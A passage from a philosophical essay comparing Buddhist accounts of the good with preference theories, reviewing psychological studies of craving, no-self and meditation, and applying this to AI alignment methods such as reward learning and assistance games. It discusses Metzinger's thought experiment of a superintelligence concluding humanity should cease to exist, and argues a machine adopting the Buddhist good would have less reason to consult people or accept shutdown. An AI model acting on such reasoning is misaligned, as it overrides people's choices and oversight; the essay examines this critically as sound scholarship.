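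"The end of dukkha" can also mean either a person's experience of being free from dukkha or merely that there is no dukkha, which is true of a stone too. Baker takes Breyer to mean the experience.

### Flourishing

Other philosophers read the Buddhist good as a kind of flourishing. In *Buddhist Ethics*, Keown argues that nirvana is a state of both virtue and happiness. His model is Aristotle, who thought that a happy person acts virtuously and also has enough external goods. The corresponding Pali terms are *kusala*, which Keown translates as virtue, and *puñña*, the merit that brings good fortune. Theravāda commentators came to believe that merit keeps people being reborn, so an arhat must leave it behind. Keown thinks this departs from the early discourses. On his reading, arhats differ from other people only in always acting well, and they enjoy the good results as anyone else would. Worldly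 goods such as wealth and friendship would then be part of a good life, though not enough for one.

Owen Flanagan holds in *The Bodhisattva's Brain* that Buddhism, like other great spiritual traditions, has a moralized idea of flourishing, and he asks whether that idea can survive without karma and rebirth. According to Hidalgo's summary, Christopher Gowans thinks Buddhism probably rules out desire theories of well-being but is compatible with objective-list theories and with theories on which a person does well by fulfilling her nature. Gowans also thinks Buddhists have said little that could count as a philosophy of well-being.

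Thompson (2020) points out in *Clarifying Why I Am Not a Buddhist* that supporters of the modern version of this reading have changed its goal. They think of awakening as a psychological state of well-being, whereas nirvana was traditionally liberation from all mental afflictions, or from the whole cycle of rebirth. This objection is about what Buddhists have historically believed, so it does not show that the modern view of the good is wrong. It also has less force against Keown, who works from the Pali texts and keeps nirvana as the goal.

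Flourishing is the most natural way to explain why Buddhists treat compassion as part of an awakened life. In *Demandingness, Well-Being and the Bodhisattva Path*, Harris (2015) describes how bodhisattvas put off final nirvana for countless lives and even pray to be reborn in the Avīci hell, where fires burn for billions of years, to save the beings there. He explains that training makes this less of a sacrifice, because a bodhisattva comes to treat other beings' well-being as her own. But someone who accepts Breyer's view can say that the bodhisattva goes there to end dukkha, so the example does not settle which theory is right.

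### Heavens, the Pure Land and the age of Metteyya

Buddhist descriptions of ideal places give more direct evidence about what would make a future good. Steven Collins's *Nirvana and Other Buddhist Felicities* (1998), the main scholarly study of these descriptions in Pali literature, discusses nirvana alongside lesser kinds of happiness, including the heavens and a future paradise on earth.

In one Buddhist heaven, "Delight in Creation", the gods create whatever they want by wishing for it. In the heaven above it, other beings create what the gods want. Both heavens come close to complete preference satisfaction, but their gods eventually die. A discourse in the *Itivuttaka*, a Pali collection, lists the signs that a god is about to die: his garlands wither, his clothes become dirty, his armpits sweat, his body loses its radiance and he no longer enjoys his throne. The other gods wish him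 a good rebirth, by which they mean a human one.

The philosopher Baker points out in *Is Buddhism without rebirth ‘nihilism with a happy face’?* that Buddhists do not deny that the gods are happy. One traditional complaint is that their happiness ends, and another is that they enjoy themselves too much to practise. Human beings suffer enough to look for a way out, but usually not so much that they can't follow it. Aśvaghoṣa's verse about firewood, which Framarin and Harris quote, adds that men overwhelmed by pleasures find no relief even in heaven. That complaint would apply even if heaven lasted for ever.

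Mahāyāna Buddhists describe a place where wishes come true without this result. In the *Larger Sukhāvatīvyūha Sūtra*, the bodhisattva who later became the Buddha Amitābha vows to create a Pure Land and describes life there. People feel well fed as soon as they think of food, and bathing water becomes warmer or cooler as they wish. They also hear the Buddhist teaching in the sound of the water whenever they want to, and in a shorter text on the same land, birds sing about the factors of awakening. Nobody there thinks of anything as "mine", and everyone is certain to reach awakening. A preference theorist could approve of the Pure Land because people get what they want, but for a Buddhist it is good mainly because nothing there prevents them from awakening.

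In *The Lion's Roar on the Wheel-Turning Monarch* (DN 26), the Buddha tells a story set in this world. A king fails to give money to the poor. Poverty leads to theft, theft to weapons and killing, and killing to lying, and over the generations the human lifespan falls from 80,000 years to ten. After a week in which people hunt each other like animals, the survivors decide to stop killing. As people give up one wrong after another, the lifespan rises back to 80,000 years. India is then rich and crowded, King Saṅkha rules without violence, and people suffer only from desire, hunger and old age. Metteyya, the next Buddha, then appears and teaches thousands of monks. King Saṅkha gives away his palace, becomes one of them and reaches the goal of the Buddhist path.

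The Buddha clearly thinks that peace and prosperity are better than poverty and violence, and that people can bring them about by treating each other well. But in this story, the person with the most to enjoy gives it all up, as the Buddha did. Prosperity in the story helps people take up the Buddhist path but doesn't replace it.

### The saṃsāric futility problem

*Saṃsāra* is the cycle of rebirth. Baker, in *Buddhism and effective altruism*, considers what someone who believes in it should think of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. He identifies what he calls the saṃsāric futility problem:

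1. Anyone who dies unawakened will be reborn.
2. Over the whole cycle, dukkha outweighs whatever is good.
3. Ordinary help improves at most a being's present life.
4. Therefore help that brings nobody closer to awakening is ineffective in the long run.

A bed net may save a child from malaria, but the child will eventually die and face dukkha again in her next life. A perfectly just society would have the same limitation. Baker argues that even a worldly utopia would be like one of the Buddhist heavens, since its citizens would be reborn elsewhere and the utopia would one day end.

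One might object that Buddhist stories praise ordinary help. In one, the future Buddha lets a starving tigress eat him so that she will not eat her cubs. Baker replies that such acts train a bodhisattva in the compassion needed to teach others. The tigress benefits for a while but stays in the cycle of rebirth.

On Baker's view, Buddhists can still care about social conditions. An ideal Buddhist society, much like the age of Metteyya, would keep everyone safe, fed and healthy, support anyone who wanted to become a monk or nun, and encourage kindness. Buddhists therefore have reason to protect a civilization in which people can practise. But Baker doubts that trying to build the ideal society is the best use of their money, because other people already spend billions on poverty and health.

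"Futile" is too strong even for someone who believes in rebirth. A painkiller is worth taking even though it wears off, and a good life has value even if a bad one follows it. Baker's argument does show that, if rebirth occurs, almost anything that speeds up awakening is more valuable than almost anything that doesn't. If there is no rebirth, the first premise is false and the argument fails. The bed net then gives a child most of the only life she will have. A Buddhist could still object that people in a utopia would have cravings, but not that their happiness was only an interval in an endless cycle.

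### Would an empty world be best?

Many modern Buddhists doubt or reject rebirth, but doing so leads to a harder problem. Jan Westerhoff, a scholar of Buddhist philosophy, raised it in a 2017 chapter that Amod Lele discusses in *In defence of Buddhism without rebirth* (2017). His argument can be put like this:

1. The goal of the Buddhist path is the complete and permanent end of dukkha.
2. If there is no rebirth, death ends a person's dukkha completely and permanently.
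3. So without rebirth, suicide would achieve the goal sooner than Buddhist practice.
4. Buddhists cannot accept this.
5. Therefore Buddhists who take this to be their goal need to believe in rebirth.

Someone who cared about others would still have a reason to stay alive, because she could relieve their suffering. But the same problem arises for the world as a whole. If dukkha is bad and its absence merely neutral, the best outcome would be for all sentient life to disappear at once. Most philosophers would reject any theory that implied this. Buddhists could appeal to their precept against killing, and in Theravāda psychology killing can never be an entirely compassionate act. The precept would forbid anyone to empty the world, but it would not show that an empty world was worse than ours.

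Whether Buddhists have to accept this conclusion depends on how pessimistic they are. Baker distinguishes weak pessimism, on which the world contains more bad than good, from strong pessimism, on which it contains nothing good. A weak pessimist might prefer an empty world to one in which the bad would always outweigh the good, but she can hope for a world better than either. A strong pessimist thinks no world could be better than an empty one.

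Views close to strong pessimism still have defenders. In *Minimalist Axiologies*, Ajantaival notes that purely negative theories of value often have Buddhist or Epicurean roots, and tries to explain how lives can be worth living even if nothing has positive value in itself. A life can be worth living, for example, because it reduces other beings' suffering. That would give people a good reason to live in a world like ours, but an empty world would have no suffering to reduce and, on this view, would lack nothing.

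Some Buddhist texts sound strongly pessimistic, but Baker argues that they don't commit Buddhists to thinking that every unawakened experience is bad overall. In these texts, the Buddha says that each of us, over our many lives, has shed more tears than there is water in the four great oceans, and Śāntideva calls a village a charnel ground full of moving corpses. Baker imagines someone walking beside a lake who sees sunlight break through the clouds and feels grateful to be alive. She can't make the view last, and part of her may want brighter colours. Her experience therefore contains dukkha, but it is still good, as a great novel is with one misprint.

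A Buddhist might answer that the walker is too deluded to judge. Baker replies that the Buddha told the Kālāmas, who were unawakened townspeople, to give up what they knew for themselves was unwholesome and take up what they knew led to happiness. That advice would be useless to people who could not recognize anything good.

Baker considers the weaker claim that dukkha must outweigh the good over a whole unawakened life. He is willing to grant that, from a Buddhist standpoint, total human welfare so far has been negative. But Buddhists think that every experience depends on causes, so with the right causes an unawakened life could be good overall. I find no comparable argument for strong pessimism in the texts he discusses, and his example of the lake is a good reason to reject it.

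The lake example shows that ordinary experience can be good, but it doesn't show what Buddhists ultimately value. Most plausibly, they value the experience of being free from dukkha, which nobody would have in an empty world. The Buddha's leper was better off cured, but death would not have cured him. On this view, a world of awakened beings would be good, and an empty world would be neither good nor bad. The first premise of Westerhoff's argument would then be false, because death would end a person's dukkha without giving her the experience of being free from it.

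Mahāyāna texts support this reading more strongly than Pali ones. Śāntideva asks what would be the point of "a liberation without sweetness", and hopes that all beings will live immeasurably long and happy lives. In the Pali discourses, the Buddha calls nirvana the greatest bliss and refuses to say that an awakened person no longer exists after death. But the monk Brahmāli argues in *What the Nikāyas Say and Do Not Say about Nibbāna* that final nirvana, as the early discourses describe it, is only the ending of the five aggregates. If he is right, nobody experiences it, and the Pali texts would support the value of felt freedom only during the years between awakening and death, which the Buddha spent teaching.

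Lele agrees with Westerhoff that the problem is real but solves it differently. In *A Buddhist argument against rebirth* (2019), he says that Buddhists must either believe in rebirth or have goals besides reducing dukkha, and he chooses other goals. His reason, given in *Beyond the removal of suffering* (2017), is that a life without joy would not be worth living, which is a major reason he married and did not become a monk. Valuing joy avoids the empty world more easily than appealing to felt freedom does, but it gives up more of the traditional view. If joy is good in itself, some of the attachments that bring it may be worth the dukkha they also bring.

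### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

The philosopher Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines an artificial superintelligence that knows more than humanity about both science and ethics. It has no hidden goals and fully respects human values. After studying human beings and other animals, it reasons as follows:

1. Sentient beings suffer and have their preferences frustrated far more often than they realize, and almost none of them has a life that is even neutral overall.
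2. Reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness.
3. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
4. Therefore it is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth not to exist.

The superintelligence also knows that people will not accept this, because evolution has given them an "existence bias" that makes them do almost anything to stay alive. Metzinger wants to show that an AI could reach such a conclusion out of compassion, with no technical fault in its design. He does not predict that any of this will happen. Anti-natalists generally oppose having children and do not call for killing anyone, so he takes their position to imply that humanity should peacefully end its own existence.

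Buddhists would agree with much of the first premise, since they also think people underestimate how unsatisfactory their lives are. Metzinger connects existence bias with *bhava-taṇhā*, the craving for existence that the Buddha described. But his superintelligence counts frustrated preferences as bad, while a Buddhist would add that satisfied craving is unsatisfactory too. Buddhists also give suffering priority in practice, but only a strong pessimist would say happiness cannot make up for any suffering.

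They would disagree most about the conclusion. On the traditional view, a being who is not born on Earth is born somewhere else, so ending human births would free nobody. It would also eliminate the kind of life in which awakening is easiest. Baker says that human extinction, voluntary or not, therefore suffers from the saṃsāric futility problem as well. The Buddha also counted the craving for non-existence as a cause of dukkha, so he would not have treated the wish to be rid of life as a sign of insight.

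A Buddhist who rejects rebirth can't give the first of these answers, but she can say that the superintelligence has overlooked a cure. Its conclusion follows only if future lives will be as bad as past ones, and Metzinger concedes that they may not be. In his Scenario 2, meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology make human lives worth living. The same AI might help by guiding people into a "selfless form of choiceless awareness", which is close to the Buddhist goal. He adds that wild animals would go on suffering even if every human being became a vegan Buddha. A Buddhist who rejects rebirth can't reply, as traditional Buddhists can, that animals will eventually be reborn as humans and have their chance then.

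### Would Buddhists want more people?

The philosopher Toby Ord describes a hopeful future in which humanity ends poverty, injustice and the suffering of animals, reaches new heights in science and art, and spreads through the reachable universe. Many effective altruists find this future attractive, and utilitarians who want to maximize total happiness have a further reason to fill space with happy people. Baker thinks Buddhists would consider it a serious mistake to prolong life in saṃsāra for its own sake, because that would be craving for existence on a vast scale. They would settle other planets only if doing so helped more beings reach awakening.

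He imagines a spacefaring Buddhist society that travels out of compassion for aliens who might need help. It would probably have far fewer people than Ord's civilization. If its members learned no aliens were within reach, they would attain full awakening and leave the cycle of rebirth as soon as they could, while Ord's civilization would keep going until the universe could no longer support it.

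If there is rebirth, a human birth adds no new being to the universe but gives an existing series of lives a good opportunity to practise. A traditional Buddhist could therefore welcome a large human population if conditions were right, and the Buddha's description of a crowded India in Metteyya's age suggests that he saw nothing wrong with one. Without rebirth, each birth creates someone who would otherwise never have faced dukkha. Baker doubts that Buddhists would want to create people so that they too could overcome it, although he notes that scholars have written very little about Buddhism and population ethics.

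This seems to conflict with the view that the experience of freedom is good, since more people could have more of it. Baker explains that Buddhist ethics starts from the problem of dukkha and looks for a solution, whereas utilitarians start from something good and try to produce as much of it as possible. Similarly, a doctor can value health without wanting more patients to cure. The comparison works well for people who would be born with craving and might never lose it, but less well for beings who would be free of craving from the start, since they would need no cure.

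## Does psychological evidence support the Buddhist premises?

Buddhists make several claims that psychologists can test: people often crave things that do them little good, recognizing that there is no self makes people less selfish and less afraid of death, and meditation weakens craving and egotism. Psychologists have strong evidence that people can want something without benefiting from it. The evidence that giving up belief in a self makes people less selfish is much weaker, and studies of meditation have produced conflicting results.

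### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson showed that wanting and liking are separate processes in the brain, even though people usually want what they like. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, much as human babies do, and the researchers used this reaction to measure liking. When they destroyed almost all the dopamine in the rats' reward pathways, the rats stopped eating and would have starved with food in front of them. But the rats still licked their lips when the researchers put sugar in their mouths.

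Berridge explains in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that wanting depends on a large, robust system that uses dopamine, while pleasure depends on a few small, fragile "hedonic hotspots". He thinks this may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

Wanting can also grow when liking does not. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* summarizes Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, according to which repeated drug use makes the dopamine system hypersensitive to the drug and to anything that signals it. An addict may then want the drug more and more without enjoying it more. Parfit's pleasureless drug is an extreme version of this. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a review from July 2026, describes a similar effect with food. Cues such as the smell of a favourite dish can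 make people eat far more of it without a matching increase in enjoyment.

So a strong desire can be poor evidence that its object will do someone good. But Berridge and Robinson put "wanting" in quotation marks because they do not mean ordinary preferences. As *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains, ordinary wanting has a goal the person can state, such as becoming a doctor, while "wanting" is an urge that a cue sets off. Harsanyi could call these urges manifest preferences rather than true ones. The experiments are therefore a bigger problem for economists who infer people's interests from their choices than for Harsanyi's claim about what makes something good.

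Berridge's work also counts against one of the Buddhist arguments. Fink held that satisfying a desire only removes the feeling that something was missing. Psychologists once explained hunger similarly, as an unpleasant drive that food relieves. Berridge argues that hunger works mainly by making food more attractive and enjoyable. If he is right, eating when hungry brings pleasure as well as relief.

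### Lottery winners and high earners

Winning a large lottery prize made Swedish players more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed players between five and 22 years after a draw and compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won little or nothing. Lotteries are a good way to test whether getting more money, which most people want, has a lasting benefit, because chance decides who wins. If everyone were like King Mandhātu, who grew bored with one heaven after another, the benefit would soon have worn off.

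The effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller. Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* lists separate questions about how satisfied people were with their life all in all, how happy they were, and their anxiety, concentration and sleep. A preference theorist will point to the result on life satisfaction, because people who judge that their lives are going well have presumably got some of what they want. A Buddhist will point out that the winners didn't feel much better, but cannot say that their satisfaction was short-lived.

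Studies of income give a similar picture. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising, and he and Kahneman agreed to work out together why their results differed. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed more than 1.7 million answers from 33,391 employed American adults, whose phones had prompted them several times a day to say how they felt at that moment.

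Happiness levelled off, at an income of about $100,000, only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money may be unable to relieve the miseries these people still have, such as bereavement or depression. For everyone else, happiness kept rising with income, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

These results don't fit the idea that more never helps, but the differences are small. The correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income was only 0.09. Typical happiness was about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as a headache. Average happiness rose with the logarithm of income, so the difference in happiness between incomes of $100,000 and $200,000 was about the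 same as between $20,000 and $40,000. Someone who wants to keep getting happier this way has to keep doubling her income, which is close to what Buddhists say about craving. The study only compares richer people with poorer ones at one time, so part of the difference may be because cheerful people earn more.

Money is also a poor stand-in for everything people want. Most people want it for the sake of other things, and neither study measured whether participants got the children, friendships or work they had hoped for. A preference theorist could add that happiness is the wrong test, since a novelist may prefer to finish her book even if writing it makes her miserable.

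The brain studies and the financial studies provide evidence of a gap between how much people want something and how much good it does them. They do not show that satisfying a desire has no value. A gain in life satisfaction that lasts more than ten years is a benefit on most theories of well-being, and these studies give no evidence that the gain was only relief.

### Tibetan monastics and the fear of death

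Parfit wrote that when he came to believe his own view of persons, he cared less about his death and more about other people. As *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* points out, whether such a view would console anyone else is an empirical question. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) tried to answer it by comparing Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans, most of them Christian or non-religious.

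They first checked that these groups had different beliefs. They asked 520 people how similar they expected to be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). Americans averaged 78.7, the three lay Asian groups averaged between 49 and 57, and the monastics averaged 6.1. All 60 monastics answered 0 for five years ahead, and 95% of them said they coped with the prospect of death by remembering that no self stays the same anyway.

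The researchers then asked 1,585 people, including 300 monastics, what frightened them about the thought of dying in a year's time. The monastics' fear of the destruction of the self averaged 5.74 out of 7, while every other group averaged between 3.04 and 3.63. Thirty Buddhist scholars, answering as they thought a good Buddhist should, averaged 2.23. But on the whole questionnaire, which also covered fears such as the effect on one's family and punishment in the afterlife, the monastics scored about the same as most other groups.

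Another question, about generosity, asked people to imagine that they had six months to live and a single dose of a medicine that would give them six months more. They could keep it or let it go to a stranger with the same disease. Of 240 monastics, 72% said they would keep the dose even if it would give the stranger more than five extra years. Only 34% of Hindus, 31% of non-religious Americans and 26% of American Christians said the same.

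Nichols and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They considered whether the monastics were just more honest, but saw no reason to think all the other groups were lying. They also considered that the monastics may have thought their own lives would do more good than a stranger's. This is possible, although the instructions described the stranger as very much like the person answering.

They prefer the explanation that the monastics deny the self but still feel like the same person throughout their lives. Remembering an experience makes it seem like one's own, whatever one believes about persons. In his autobiography, the Tibetan saint Milarepa describes coming home to find his mother's bones in a heap of rags, and he writes about the grief as his own rather than as something that happened to an earlier set of aggregates. Christians and Hindus also expect a soul to survive death. A monastic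 who has given up that expectation but still feels like one person in this life may see death as the end of the only self he has really believed in.

The study covers only one Buddhist tradition, and the choice about giving up medicine was hypothetical. Monastics also differ from laypeople in many ways besides their view of the self, so something else about monastic life could explain their answers. Even so, the differences are too large to dismiss, and they are the opposite of what we would expect if accepting the doctrine of no-self were enough to reduce self-concern.

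### Feeling connected to one's future self

Nichols and his colleagues had some reason for their prediction. In *Selfless giving* (2013), Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols found that people who expected to change more over time gave more to others, and that leading people to expect more change made them more generous. But in *On intertemporal selfishness* (2011), Bartels and Urminsky found that students about to graduate were less willing to wait for a larger reward if they had read that graduation would change who they were.

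These findings suggest that people's concern for their own future varies with how connected they feel to it, which Parfit thought could be reasonable. But from a Buddhist point of view, weaker concern for one's future is only partly welcome. A young woman who cares less about her sixty-year-old self has more money to give away, but also more to spend on what she craves today. Śāntideva wanted people to stop favouring their present selves as well as their future ones, and feeling distant from a future self does not achieve that.

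Bartels and his colleagues asked students about ordinary changes in personality, values and goals. A student can expect to be very different in ten years without doubting that she will still exist. This may be why the students' results conflict with those from the monasteries. The students were probably reporting how they felt about their futures, while the 60 identical answers of zero from the monasteries seem more like statements of doctrine.

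### Can a survey of beliefs test a claim about insight?

Tibetan philosophers would not have been very surprised by the monastics' fear. They distinguish two ways of clinging to a self. Philosophical self-grasping is a belief that people learn from a religion or a theory and can lose by thinking the arguments through. Innate self-grasping is Candrakīrti's everyday sense of "I", and the tradition holds that only prolonged meditation can remove it. None of the monastics in *Death and the Self* was a long-term meditator.

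A survey of beliefs cannot show whether insight reduces fear, because people can believe in no-self without having practised. To test the claim, researchers have to study people who practise.

### Does meditation quiet the ego?

Jochen Gebauer and his colleagues doubted that psychological evidence supports the Buddhist premises. They started from the finding that when people practise a skill, it becomes important to their self-image and they tend to overrate themselves at it. In *Mind-Body Practices and the Self* (2018), they followed 93 German yoga students for 15 weeks and 162 meditators for four weeks, comparing each person's answers just after practising with their answers at other times. After practising, people had higher opinions of themselves, as measured by questions about self-esteem, how they compared with other participants, and "communal narcissism", an inflated view of how much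 good one does. Their higher self-ratings also accounted for some of the improvement in their well-being. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Yoga and Meditation May Enhance, Not Diminish, Our Sense of Self*, Gebauer says it is healthy to overestimate oneself slightly.

In *Mind-Body Practices and Self-Enhancement* (2021), Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues repeated both experiments in Canada with 97 yoga students and 300 university students, following plans they had registered in advance. They again found more self-enhancement after practice but did not clearly confirm that this happened because the practice had become central to people's self-image.

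The meditators in these experiments practised loving-kindness meditation, in which people deliberately produce warm feelings towards themselves and others, so it isn't surprising that they then liked themselves more. Nyklíček, Ostafin and Boekhorst (2024), in *Does Mindfulness Decrease or Increase Egoic Functioning?*, tested mindfulness meditation, in which people observe what is happening without judging it. This is closer to the practice that is supposed to reveal the absence of a self. They had 82 American students listen to 20 minutes of mindfulness instructions or to passages from a textbook on research methods. Both groups rated themselves above average on good qualities, but the mindfulness group's ratings were half a standard deviation lower. However, the sample was small, nobody measured the students beforehand, and the difference in narcissism was not statistically significant.

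Nyklíček and colleagues also followed 165 people through an eight-week mindfulness course. By the end, participants were slightly less insistent on having things their own way (an effect size of 0.31) but slightly more inclined to refuse to do things they didn't like (0.24). The second change could be selfishness or people learning to say no. The study had no comparison group, so the course may not have caused either change.

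Randomized trials allow firmer conclusions about cause. *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* (Kreplin, Farias and Brazil, 2018) combined the trials in healthy adults and found that meditation increased compassion and empathy but had no effect on aggression, prejudice or how connected people felt to others. Compassion increased only in trials where the meditation teacher was also an author of the study or the comparison group was a waiting list. Some of the effect may therefore have come from the teachers' enthusiasm or the participants' expectations.

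Researchers have studied craving itself mostly in people trying to give up drugs. In *Mindfulness training for smoking cessation* (2011), a trial with 88 smokers, Brewer and colleagues found that 31% of those who learned mindfulness were not smoking after 17 weeks, against 6% of those on a standard programme. Garrison and colleagues later tested a mindfulness app in *Craving to Quit* (2020) and found no difference in how many people had stopped smoking after six months. However, cravings were less likely to lead to smoking in people who used the app. This fits Payutto's claim that people can interrupt the sequence from feeling to craving to action, although here the interruption came after the craving. These results do not show that meditation reduces the much wider range of cravings that Buddhists have in mind.

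### Experienced meditators and death

A few weeks of mindfulness fall far short of awakening, but some recent studies look at people with much more practice. In *Training the embodied self in its impermanence*, Dor-Ziderman, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity in 38 experienced practitioners of insight meditation. Participants saw the same face several times and then a slightly altered one, a change the brain normally responds to about a quarter of a second later. In an earlier group from the general population, this response disappeared when the face was their own and a word connected with death stood above it, but not when the face was a stranger's or the word was merely unpleasant. The researchers interpret this as an automatic assumption that death happens to other people. In the meditators the response did not disappear, and it was related to having had more positive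 experiences of the self dissolving.

The same laboratory then tested 50 long-term users of ayahuasca, an Amazonian psychedelic that many people take to come to terms with death. *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users* (Dor-Ziderman, David and Berkovich-Ohana, 2025) reports that the users said they feared death less than the meditators or the general population did, yet their brain responses looked like those of the general population. This supports the distinction between philosophical and innate self-grasping, since a person can evidently feel at peace with death when asked about it and still react automatically as others do. However, the users with the strongest signs of denial were also the most satisfied with their lives, which a Buddhist would not expect. The researchers treat this correlation as preliminary.

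These studies compare people who chose to meditate with people who did not, so the groups may differ because calmer people are more likely to take up meditation. Randomized trials avoid this problem but involve much less practice. *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* (Anālayo, Medvedev and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of brief mindfulness exercises. *Embracing change* cites it as evidence that mindfulness reduces self-reported fear of dying.

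Less fear does not always come with more concern for others. In *Contemplative Practice and Responses to Mortality Salience*, Puvia, Simione and colleagues (2026) reminded 24 experienced Sufi meditators and 31 non-meditators in Iran of their own deaths. Afterwards the Sufis were less anxious, but only the non-meditators became more favourable towards other people on an indirect test of attitudes. Puvia and her colleagues think the non-meditators were defending themselves against fear and the Sufis had no need to. The Sufis' calm may have nothing to do with no-self, since their tradition describes death as a wedding night with God.

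### Making the claim testable

The appeal to insight is a fair reply to *Death and the Self*, but it can easily be used to explain away any result. If a woman meditates for twenty years and still keeps the medicine, a Buddhist could say that she has not yet had the insight. But if the only sign of insight is that a person is no longer selfish or afraid, then insight removes selfishness and fear by definition, and no study could show otherwise.

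To avoid this, researchers would have to decide who has insight before measuring anyone's selfishness. They could use hours of practice, detailed reports of meditation experiences or the judgement of experienced teachers. They could then ask these people to choose whether to give up something real for others. If the most advanced meditators were no more generous than beginners, Buddhists would have to accept this as evidence against the claim. Dor-Ziderman and his colleagues took a step in this direction when they compared brain responses with reports of the self dissolving, but a brain response to a face is very different from a decision to give up six months of life.

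A good result would also be hard to interpret. Researchers can't randomly assign people to twenty years of meditation, and people who have bad experiences are more likely to stop. The August 2026 review *From the attenuation of self-boundaries to inner peace* notes that changes in the sense of self during these practices can be destabilizing. If only the people who benefit keep going, a study of long-term meditators will make the practice look better than it is.

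Most people will never meditate for that long, so the monastics' answers are more relevant evidence for them. Those answers suggest that a person can become fully convinced that she has no self and still want much the same things for herself as before.

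## What does the argument imply for AI built to satisfy preferences?

Most people will go on wanting things whatever philosophers conclude about the self, and AI developers have based much of their work on what people want. The Buddhist arguments count against making it an AI's goal to satisfy those wants, because the AI could succeed by feeding people's cravings or by giving them new ones that are easy to satisfy. The arguments don't count against learning what people want, since an AI could hardly help people without knowing this.

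### Learning a reward from choices

Companies that make chatbots commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A program uses many such choices to estimate a reward for each answer, a number *r* meant to show how good people think it is. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards.

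The program needs an assumption about how choices depend on rewards. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that developers usually assume people are "noisily rational". The more useful an option is to someone, the more likely she is to choose it, but she sometimes chooses a worse one. The probability that she chooses an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is its expected utility and β measures how reliably she chooses. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. When there are only two options, A and B, and β is one, this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula:

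P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If A and B have the same reward, people choose A half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, 88%. The program finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose the Buddha's leper chooses burning embers over itching sores 88 times out of 100. The formula then gives the embers a reward two points higher than the itching. This difference predicts his next choice well, but it doesn't show that the embers do him any good. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so subtracting 100 points from both would leave them unchanged. And since nobody offered him a cure, his choices don't show how much better a cure would be.

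People who rate a chatbot's answers usually follow a company's instructions about what makes an answer good, so their choices, unlike the leper's, reflect standards such as accuracy more than what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize developers for confusing these judgements with people's preferences all things considered. The Buddhist criticism applies more directly to recommender systems, whose designers often assume that the item a user is most likely to click on is the one she finds most rewarding.

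Developers could try to correct for people's mistakes, but behaviour alone doesn't reveal which choices are mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that people's choices are compatible with absurd explanations, such as that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule these out. Inferring people's real preferences therefore has to start with a theory of how people go wrong. A psychologist who starts with a list of biases, such as giving too much weight to losses, would infer quite different preferences from the same purchases than a Buddhist who starts with craving and the illusion of self.

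### Assistance games

Russell's proposal for safe AI relies on assistance games, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others introduced in 2016 under another name. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows what these are. The machine starts with a range of possible preferences and revises their probabilities as it observes what she does.

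This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose it could book her a holiday that, as far as it can tell, is equally likely to gain her ten points or lose her ten. Booking without asking has an expected value of zero. If the machine suggests the holiday and she accepts only when it would be good for her, the expected value is five, because half the time she gains ten points and otherwise nothing happens. Russell hopes the same reasoning would lead a machine to let people switch it off.

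The calculation assumes that she can tell whether the holiday would be good for her. If she is wrong one time in five, the value of asking falls from five to three, and if she is wrong half the time, it falls to zero. In Russell's version this is a minor worry, because her own preferences are the standard and she knows them fairly well. It becomes serious if we replace her preferences with the Buddhist good. The Buddha held that people who crave sense pleasures have perception as skewed as the leper's, and a machine that accepted this view would have little reason to consult them. Changing the goal this way would weaken the feature meant to make the machine safe, unless people have a right to decide that doesn't depend on how well they judge their own good.

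Keeping Russell's goal also has a drawback. His machine is uncertain about what a person wants, but not about whether getting it would be good for them. However long it observed an addict, it could conclude only that he wanted the drug or that, at a deeper level, he wanted to stop.

### The four theses of preferentism

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the name "preferentism" for the family of views behind these methods. They divide it into four theses:

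1. People's behaviour is well described as an approximate attempt to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a utility function can represent those preferences.
2. Rational agents maximize expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
3. An AI is aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI is aligned with many people if it acts to satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

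The Buddhist attack on craving applies most directly to the thesis about aligning AI with one person. If satisfying a craving is good at most as relief, a machine that maximizes satisfaction is designed for the wrong goal. The thesis about aligning AI with many people has the same fault, because adding up cravings does not turn them into benefits. The doctrine of no-self gives no further reason to object to adding up preferences across people. Śāntideva's argument would even support doing so, since it gives nobody's interests special weight.

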